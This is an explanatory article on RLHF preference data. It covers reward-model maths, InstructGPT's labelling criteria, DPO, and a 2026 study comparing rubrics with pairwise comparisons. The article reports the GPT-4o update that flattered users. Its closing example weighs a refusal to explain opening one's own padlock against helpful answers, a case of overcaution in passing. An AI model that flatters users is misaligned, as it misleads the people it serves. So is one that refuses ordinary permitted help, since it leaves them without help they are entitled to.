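# Human rankings of model responses as a training signal: what labellers judge, and how many judgements are enough

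## How does a labeller's ranking become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their responses. A developer shows a person, called a labeller, two or more responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. A judgement between two responses is called a comparison. A ranking orders several responses and can be split into comparisons. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices, and uses its predictions to adjust the language model. OpenAI used RLHF on the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it to build Claude.

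Judgements of this kind are expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on the method, Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. The cost is one reason to care about the claim that a few hundred to a few thousand careful comparisons can be enough. That claim could mean that a small set can teach a model one narrow behaviour, that it can train a reward model that works across all kinds of prompt, or that a curated set can beat a larger and noisier one. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, and all three depend on how much a single comparison contributes to training.

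### Pretraining, demonstrations, comparisons

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, scraps of news and a remark about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

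Developers usually take a model beyond raw text prediction by first training it on demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to reproduce token by token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with imitation alone. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones.

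The core intuition for using comparisons, according to Lambert, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks, and the model isn't limited by how well the labeller can write.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had evidence for that last point. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked labellers to choose between each model's summary and the original poster's own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only on demonstrations, won 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. After the team controlled for length, their larger model trained on comparisons still beat the human summaries about 65% of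 the time.

Two years later the same company applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and built three sets of data. Roughly 13,000 prompts came with demonstrations, and 33,000 came with rankings of model responses. Another 31,000 had no human labels and were used in the final stage. The model trained on the demonstrations was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The policy, which began as a copy of that model, is the language model that the developer continues training to produce responses. The reward model was a similar network, but it takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that predicts which response people prefer.

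### Rankings and ratings

Ratings, in which a labeller scores each response by itself, say from 1 to 5, require every labeller to have the same idea of what a 4 is and to apply it consistently over time. A relative judgement avoids most of that difficulty because the same person judges both responses at the same moment, by the same standard. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, did this by pairing the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

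A labeller comparing two responses can record how strongly they prefer one. On a five-point scale, the options are "A much better", "A better", "tie", "B better" and "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so labellers could not declare a tie. But before training its reward model, Anthropic kept only which response the labeller preferred, as Lambert notes, and others have done the same.

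InstructGPT's labellers rated and ranked responses in one sitting. They first saw each response alone, rated its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses from best to worst, guided by written instructions on what to value. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs when they trained the reward model. The reward model therefore learned nothing from ties, but forcing labellers to choose might have been worse, since it would have added nearly random labels.

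### From an ordering to a score

The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out as follows. Suppose that each item i has a hidden strength p_i, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge choosing i over j is

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Scores are easier to handle if they can take any value, so write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives, for two responses A and B,

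P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The logistic function, σ, converts any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten points to every score leaves each probability unchanged.

To build the reward model, a developer takes a language model and removes the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities. A small layer that outputs a single number takes its place. At first the numbers mean nothing. Training makes them useful by maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. For one comparison in which the labeller chose A over B, that amounts to minimising the loss

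loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B).

The loss is close to zero when A's score is much higher than the other response's, and 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When A's score is lower, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A > B > C > D. The ranking yields six comparisons, one for each pair. Suppose also that partway through training, the reward model scores the responses 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

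| Pair (labeller's choice first) | Score gap | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The mean loss over the six pairs is about 0.23. The reward model orders every pair as the labeller did, but the loss is above zero because the model assigns only moderate probability to some of the labeller's preferences, with the lowest for B over C. If the labeller had ranked B above A, that pair's loss would have been 1.31 instead of 0.31.

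Training now changes the parameters to lower the mean. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability: 0.38 for B over C, but only 0.05 for A over D, which the model already predicts with confidence. The pushes on each response add up to +0.50 for A, +0.23 for B, −0.38 for C and −0.35 for D. Training pushes C down slightly harder than D, although the labeller put D last, because C's score was too close to B's.

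Each training step changes scores only by changing the network's parameters, which also produce the scores for every other prompt and response. A step that lowers C's score therefore also lowers the scores of texts that resemble C in ways the network has picked up. Without this spillover, the network could not learn from comparisons how to score responses to new prompts. But if the better responses in a dataset also happen to be longer, the same spillover can lead the network to give longer responses higher scores on every prompt.

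### What the label discards

If a labeller ranks A above B because B contains an invented date, the loss includes only the order, not the reason. The reward model can learn the reason only from patterns across many comparisons. When a labeller prefers a long, accurate response to a short, inaccurate one, the ranking fits "accuracy is better" and "length is better" equally well. Only comparisons in which length and accuracy don't vary together can distinguish the two. InstructGPT's labellers did record some of their reasons in the yes-or-no answers, but the loss that Ouyang and colleagues minimised doesn't use them.

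Strength of preference is also lost. Score gaps don't restore it, because they reflect how often labellers choose one response, not how much better they think it is. If many labellers judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the average loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), where d is the score gap. This is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best gap is 1.0 if 73% choose A and 2.9 if 95% do. A misspelt name that nearly everyone notices can thus produce a wider gap than a serious difference in quality on which labellers split. Some developers restore part of this information by adding a margin to the loss for strong preferences.

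When only one labeller has judged a pair, the observed share is 0 or 1. If that pair were the only data, no finite gap would minimise the loss, and training would keep widening the gap for as long as it ran. The other comparisons and stopping early both limit this to some extent. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once.

The label also shows only that the chosen response was better than the alternatives on the screen, not that any of them was good. Lambert notes that every response in a set may be correct, or every one wrong, and the comparisons remain useful for training. Four wrong answers to a medical question still yield six pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model has no natural zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The InstructGPT team set one by convention, shifting all scores so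 that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Finally, reducing a labeller's judgement to a single number loses information, because the number combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The slides of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list other difficulties with preferences, which drift over time, depend on framing and can be intransitive. An intransitive labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those preferences, since it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, and a labeller who has to sort responses into a ranking cannot express them.

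### Why InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses

Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers between four and nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. Labellers spend much of their time understanding the prompt, and ranking several responses lets them compare many pairs after reading it once. K responses contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. With 33,207 training prompts, the project had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team removed ties.

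The pairs are far from independent, however. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. All 36 also come from one person's reading of one prompt, so a labeller who misunderstood the request could make them all unreliable.

This caused overfitting when the team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate observation. After a single pass, the reward model had become good at the training pairs at the expense of new ones. A response from a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same text for eight separate updates. The team then kept all the pairs from a prompt together, averaged the loss over them as in the table above, and treated the result as one item in a training batch. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a great deal. The change also saved computing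 time, because the model needs to process each response only once rather than once for every pair. In the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues mention only this saving where they describe the method, though readers can learn more about the data from the overfitting.

The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much a dataset contains. A thousand comparisons may come from a thousand prompts with two responses each, or from 28 prompts with nine responses each, which yield 1,008 pairs. The second dataset covers a tiny part of what users ask, however carefully it was made. That might be tolerable for a narrow behaviour but would be a serious gap for a general reward model, so any claim about "a few thousand comparisons" should also give the number of prompts.

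### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the labellers' judgements reach the policy only through its scores. The developer draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update, and ran 256,000 of these rounds on 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

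That makes the score's errors important. The reward model has learned from a limited collection of responses, and its predictions are least trustworthy for text unlike anything in that collection. An algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find such text. For this reason the quantity that the policy maximises includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write it as

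R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and π_start(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets the price of moving.

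InstructGPT used β = 0.02, but even a coefficient this small can produce a noticeable penalty on a long response. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 20% more probable than it was under the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio is then 200 × ln 1.2, or about 36.5, and the penalty is 0.73, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.27. Stiennon and colleagues say the term is meant to keep the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model saw in training.

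The penalty guards against over-optimisation, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. Researchers have tracked this decline by asking people to judge policies at successive stages of training. Lambert teaches a public example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025. The updated model validated nearly anything users told it. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. The company's own metrics had looked healthy during training, with no sign of the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April.

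Even with the penalty, InstructGPT's first policies got worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of direct comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

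Another safeguard is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, because comparisons between its old responses become less informative about its new ones. Developers therefore try to collect on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model in training or a close relative. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the models trained on demonstrations, and some came from later policies. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, by Lambert's count. Lambert adds that the benefit of on-policy data is not well documented, although the published successes with several rounds of RLHF are consistent with it. If on-policy data does matter, a small dataset that worked for one model may work less well for another.

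### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues released in May 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes it as a way to solve the same RLHF objective without a reward model or a reinforcement learning optimiser. The idea rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the score minus the drift penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) × e^(r/β). Solving for the score gives r = β ln [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt, and that term cancels in a difference. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives, for a labeller who chose A over B,

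loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(A | x) / π_start(A | x)] − β ln [π(B | x) / π_start(B | x)] ).

Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B. It can fall even while both become less probable, provided B drops further, so the loss, like the label, doesn't measure how good either response is. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO made preference training possible for groups that could not get the full pipeline to run, though they took until about autumn 2023 to find suitable data and settings.

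### Human comparisons in 2026

For about a year after ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was almost a synonym for everything developers did to a model after pretraining. Developers now also use other methods at this stage, which The RLHF Book divides into training on demonstrations, preference training of the kind described here, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces both the labeller and the reward model. For example, it checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct and rewards the policy accordingly. Preference training is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact.

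Automatic checks, which don't require a labeller to compare responses, have taken a growing share of the training effort. DeepSeek R1, the model that made this method famous, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, single experiments on how such training scales were using between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

Programs can also create comparisons without anyone having to read the responses. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer runs the request through a model twice, once with the condition about the letter and once without it. The first poem then becomes the preferred response to the full request, and the second becomes the rejected one. The method works for any requirement that the developer can add or remove, but not for judgements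 such as which of two condolence letters is kinder.

For questions of that sort, the alternative to a human labeller is AI feedback, where a language model reads the two responses and chooses between them. Many teams that are new to RLHF use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model and collect no human comparisons, because of the expense and organisation involved. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early data wasted while the buyer and supplier settle what they want. At the large companies, professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, but much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and setting tasks at the edge of what models can do. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

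Open releases don't fill that gap either. As of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human comparisons and a description of how the developer gathered them. The largest recent public collections made for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Most public evidence on how many human comparisons are enough therefore comes from datasets like these and from research papers that describe their labelling in detail. The InstructGPT paper still has one of the fullest descriptions.

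## What are labellers told to look for?

Developers differ in how much written guidance they give labellers on what makes one response better than another. OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave InstructGPT's labellers, taken from the final evaluations of the finished models. Researchers rewrote passages that confused people during the project, and the instructions for labelling training data prioritised the same criteria in a different order.

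### InstructGPT's three criteria

Labellers first had to work out what the user wanted. Some prompts state the request directly, such as asking for a story about a wise frog. Others only imply it, as when a user pastes in several film reviews, each followed by a verdict, and ends with a review that has none, or types the first line of a story and stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers had to infer the user's intention as best they could and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The paper acknowledges that labellers who see only the prompt may still misread what the user meant.

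OpenAI then asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave a definition and examples for each.

A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. That includes answering the question they meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. It also means avoiding some kinds of invention. A model asked for a polite reply to an email shouldn't make up an excuse and propose next weekend instead, though it can invent the context for an email to Socrates.

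A truthful response contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary shouldn't add details that aren't in the original. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise, because replying that the reason is unclear would leave the user believing that she did.

Researchers often call this second criterion "honest", and OpenAI used that word for its general aim. But judging honesty requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer a model's beliefs. They settled for truthfulness, which a labeller can at least try to check against the facts.

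A harmless response does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage property, or harm the institutions and resources that people depend on. OpenAI's examples include not demeaning members of particular groups, not writing sexual or violent content unless the user asks for it, and not giving bad advice about real situations.

Much of the guidance comes from the examples. Two labellers could both accept "follow the user's intention" and still disagree about most responses, whereas the Clinton example settles how to judge a whole class of cases. But no list of examples covers everything that users type, and OpenAI told labellers to use their best judgement. It also gave them some rules for trading the criteria off against one another and, for borderline cases, a question that calls for an overall impression: which response would they rather receive from a customer assistant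 who was trying to help?

The criteria also depended on the task. In a separate test of toxic language, models had to continue the start of a sentence, sometimes a rude or violent one, respectfully and plausibly. Labellers scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 2, noted whether it was more or less toxic than they would expect from the opening, and rated how naturally it followed on a scale from 1 to 7. The model trained only on demonstrations wrote the least toxic text, but its continuations followed least naturally and labellers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate.

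### The yes-or-no questions

InstructGPT's labellers answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each response, which fall into four rough groups.

| Subject | What the labeller marked |
|---|---|
| The task | Fails to follow the instruction; satisfies a constraint in the instruction |
| Facts | Makes up information |
| Possible harm | Inappropriate for a customer assistant; sexual content; violent content; encourages or fails to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrates a protected class; harmful advice |
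| Stance | Expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement |

The list of possible harms is long because a simpler question didn't work. Earlier in the project, labellers marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph does harm if a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it might be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. Labellers had little evidence of the intended use because the prompts came from an interface for trying out the models, not from finished products.

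A labeller can answer most of the narrower questions by reading the response. These questions are easier partly because they are different from whether a response causes harm, and Ouyang and colleagues call them proxies. For example, a thriller that a user requested may contain violence and hurt nobody. To identify "harmful advice", a labeller still has to do some guesswork about who will follow the advice and what will happen to them.

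The answers gave OpenAI information that rankings could not. On tasks where a response should use only what is in the prompt, such as summarising a document, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. But apart from failing to follow instructions, inventing facts and being unsuitable for a customer assistant, most of the listed faults were too rare to show significant differences between models.

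### Criteria for a single task

Guidelines can be more specific when every prompt asks for the same thing. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages first, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Labellers wrote demonstrations and compared summaries under the same guidelines, which had three main criteria:

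- **Coverage.** Everything in the summary should be important, and nothing more important should be missing. Labellers penalised gratuitous detail as well as omissions.
- **Accuracy.** Everything in the summary should faithfully reflect the passage.
- **Coherence.** The summary should make sense to someone who hasn't seen the passage.

A fourth criterion, abstraction, favoured larger arcs and themes over a list of events. It applied mainly to the later stages, and labellers decided how much weight to give it. Summaries should also follow rules of style, for example by using the present tense and putting anything the reader can't be sure of in square brackets.

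The most unusual rule, set by Wu and colleagues, told labellers to judge each summary by how well it used its length. Longer summaries can include more, so labellers who value information will tend to favour them. Under the rule, labellers comparing a summary of 100 tokens with one of 200 had to choose the one that made better use of its tokens. In the resulting data, length had no significant effect on judged quality, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had found it a serious confounder in their Reddit summaries. The rule probably helped, though the two projects also used different texts and models.

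Labellers judged accuracy against the text that the model had received, not against the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who followed the guideline might have had no grounds to object. This definition of accuracy made the judgement manageable, but it let through an error that any reader of the novel would spot.

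### Anthropic leaves it to the labeller

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They wanted to test a training method rather than define the words, and they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. On that view, a long definition risks replacing those intuitions with something cruder.

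Unlike InstructGPT's labellers, Anthropic's crowdworkers held the conversations themselves, choosing between two responses at each turn. Those collecting helpfulness data asked the model for help with text-based tasks, such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest response. Because they had written the requests, they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant.

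Harmlessness had its own dataset. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then chose the *more* harmful of two responses. The conversation continued from that response, which let workers explore bad behaviour thoroughly. Bai and colleagues warn that the resulting data is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, since the conversations get steadily worse. Because the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets were separate, workers didn't have to weigh help against harm in a single choice.

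The team did not make honesty a focus, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it more efficiently.

The loose instructions worked reasonably well. Reward models trained on this data did far better than ordinary language models on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers that Anthropic had written earlier, and the team concluded that the crowdworkers had taught the models what it intended. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. Crowdworkers provided both the training labels and these judgements, so any taste they shared would have favoured the model. And since no group of workers received detailed definitions, we can't tell from this project whether such definitions would have produced better data.

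Leaving the criteria to intuition also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a model is learning to do. Later in 2022, Anthropic wrote down more of its standard for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* describes a method that replaces human labels for harm with a language model's judgements, based on a short list of principles. The company continued to use human comparisons for helpfulness.

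### The Model Spec

Developers have since published much longer accounts of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released a first draft of its *Model Spec* in May 2024. The document lists objectives and defaults for the company's models and ways to resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI wrote that it intended researchers and data labellers to use the Spec as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft itself, although parts came from documentation it already used for RLHF.

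Some of the Model Spec's defaults resemble the instructions given to InstructGPT's labellers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes asking clarifying questions when necessary and being thorough but efficient, and the older instructions also favoured asking for clarification and warned against rambling. Other defaults, such as not trying to change anyone's mind, have no counterpart in the published InstructGPT text. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a newsletter post, traces the Spec back through talks by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman to the InstructGPT instructions.

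The Spec is therefore a plausible guide to what OpenAI's labellers look for, but the 2024 statements describe a plan and can't establish what those labellers use in 2026. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the document, without labellers. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, meant to make intended behaviour explicit to users and policymakers as well as in training.

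A published standard does not guarantee that training has instilled it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using prompts that targeted individual statements in the guidelines and a language model to grade the responses. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between the models' behaviour and the guidelines. Some of these may come from errors by the grading model, but the result is enough reason not to assume that a specification describes what labellers have rewarded.

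Vendors that recruit labellers also draft instructions. *Example RLHF guidelines*, posted by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, describes a two-month project that would collect people's preferences and their reasons for them. It asks contributors to aim for "helpful, accurate, and safe responses". It is a vendor's template, so it shows the form such documents take but is not evidence of any particular developer's rules.

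### Lawyers with and without a rubric

All of these labellers made an overall choice, whatever criteria they had read. The alternative is to score a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and add up the points. Rubrics leave a record of why each response earned its score. Critics in educational research object that markers often recognise good work by features they could not have listed in advance, and that a marker's general impression of an essay affects the scores for individual criteria. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone noted in 1927 that relative judgements have an advantage over ratings, and rubric scores lack that advantage too.

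*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in commercial law. Its 30 tasks came from a private collection written by former lawyers at large firms, and included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first client interview. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and others reviewed it. The rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria and could deduct points for faults such as invented material.

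To test which method works better, the researchers needed a correct answer that came from neither method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels of quality. The prompts differed only in whether six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, were all set to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for each task. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. They were also fairly subtle, as GPT-5.4 chose the excellent version over the good one in 69 of 100 trials.

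Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the documents. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the rest came through a data company, Snorkel AI. Their median experience was ten years. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs, alternating methods from task to task. They could not declare a tie in a comparison, even when the choice felt arbitrary. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours of work, which Yang and colleagues value at $48,500.

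| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the judged order of the three levels matches the intended one and −1 when it is the reverse. Yang and colleagues calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgements. For rubrics they averaged the scores at each level, and for comparisons they fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which also links choices to scores in a reward model.

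Pooling explains why 0.908 looks so much better than 66.9%. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons did about that well, putting good above intermediate on 93% of tasks, excellent above good on 83%, and excellent above intermediate on 97%. The pooled rubric scores gave the intended order on 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks, where guessing would give 50%. For a developer who buys one judgement per pair, 66.9% is the more relevant figure, and it means about one label in three goes against the intended order.

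The difference in time is also larger than it looks, because a comparison covers two documents and a rubric score covers only one. At the median speeds, making all three comparisons among three documents takes about 6 minutes, and scoring the three documents takes about 14.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

Yang and colleagues found that, on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between documents of different quality were ties, meaning that both documents had earned the point or neither had. When the scores differed, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. For example, excellent documents scored higher than intermediate ones on the same criterion in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%. Removing the penalties barely changed the lawyers' results.

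The team also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Most matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, usually completeness. A completeness criterion can give a memo credit for mentioning a filing deadline without measuring the quality of its reasoning about that deadline.

The ties may also have arisen because Claude, which wrote all three documents from the same source material, made most of the required legal points at every quality level. If so, the similar rubric scores were correct, and the lawyers' comparisons reflected differences in presentation. The "intended order" is only the order of quality Claude was instructed to produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may reflect how well these particular rubrics matched the way they varied quality, and that other rubrics might do better.

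Length makes this reading more plausible. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and the document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate length from quality, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-quality documents to be longer than the excellent ones, by about the same margin as they had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

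Suppose that length helped the excellent document before the change exactly as much as it hurt afterwards. Writing L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, in percentage points,

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing went with length. With lengths balanced, they would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time, not much above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% comes from a subset of pairs and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. A longer legal memo may also be better, since it has room for exceptions and edge cases, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. Still, the experiment leaves the size of the comparisons' advantage in considerable doubt.

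Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the document of higher intended quality 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or cared about things that the six qualities left out.

Eight language models that repeated both exercises all did better with comparisons than with rubrics, so lawyers' impatience with long forms can't be the whole explanation. A bias towards longer documents, shared by lawyers and models, could still contribute, and the study covers only one profession in one country. In its documents, all six qualities also rise and fall together, whereas a human draft is more likely to be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The researchers found a similar advantage for comparisons when GPT-5.4 judged documents with such mixed qualities, but they did not repeat this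 test with lawyers.

### The case for rubrics as rewards

Rubrics have done better as a training signal. A judge, often another language model, scores each of the policy's responses against a list of criteria, and the total is the reward. Yang and colleagues summarise the evidence for rubrics. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reported that policies trained on checklists followed instructions better than policies trained with preference-based reward models, and in some settings needed fewer examples. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that rubric rewards in medicine and science beat both direct numerical ratings and comparisons with a reference answer.

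These results conflict with *JudgmentBench* less than they might seem to. Instructions often break down into items a judge can check one by one, such as the number of paragraphs or a word to avoid, so checklists should do well on them. The medical and scientific result is about rubrics versus ratings, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat human comparisons. Such work also commonly assumes that a rubric derived from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. That may be true where experts agree on the answer, but lawyers often disagree.

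A stronger argument for rubrics is that they keep the reasons that a comparison discards. If a model starts to perform badly, a developer can see which criterion its responses fail. In principle, the reasons could also make each judgement more useful in training, which would matter a great deal to anyone with only a few hundred judgements. The book-summary project offers some early evidence against this. Wu and colleagues had labellers highlight the words where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or poor in coverage, then trained a model on those annotations before turning it into a reward model, but this did not help. They described the attempt as very exploratory and remained keen on the idea. They also trained a reward model to predict ratings from 1 to 7, and it was about as accurate as the one trained on comparisons.

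Developers can combine rubrics and comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a comparison instead of to produce a score, which is close to what InstructGPT's labellers did when they answered the yes-or-no questions before ranking. Other researchers derive rubrics from comparisons that people have already made. *JudgmentBench* covers only evaluation, but it proposes training one reward model on the lawyers' comparisons and another on their rubric scores, then testing both on tasks not used in training. With only 30 tasks to divide between training and testing, the experiment could compare the two signals for this kind of legal work but could show little about a general reward model.

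## Which criterion wins when accuracy, helpfulness and safety conflict?

A labeller who ranks responses by overall quality has to decide how much each criterion matters, even without guidance on how to do so. Suppose a user has lost the key to the padlock on their shed and asks how to open it. The labeller sees three responses:

- The full answer explains step by step how to pick the lock, but wrongly says to turn it hard, when a light touch works better.
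- The cautious answer has no errors, but it only recommends calling a locksmith.
- The refusal declines to discuss opening locks, in case the shed belongs to somebody else.

A labeller who puts helpfulness first will rank the full answer top, then the cautious answer, then the refusal. One who puts truthfulness and harmlessness first will rank the cautious answer top, then the refusal, which contains no false statement and can't help a burglar, and the full answer last.

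| Pair | Winner if helpfulness comes first | Winner if truthfulness and harmlessness come first |
|---|---|---|
| Full or cautious | Full | Cautious |
| Full or refusal | Full | Refusal |
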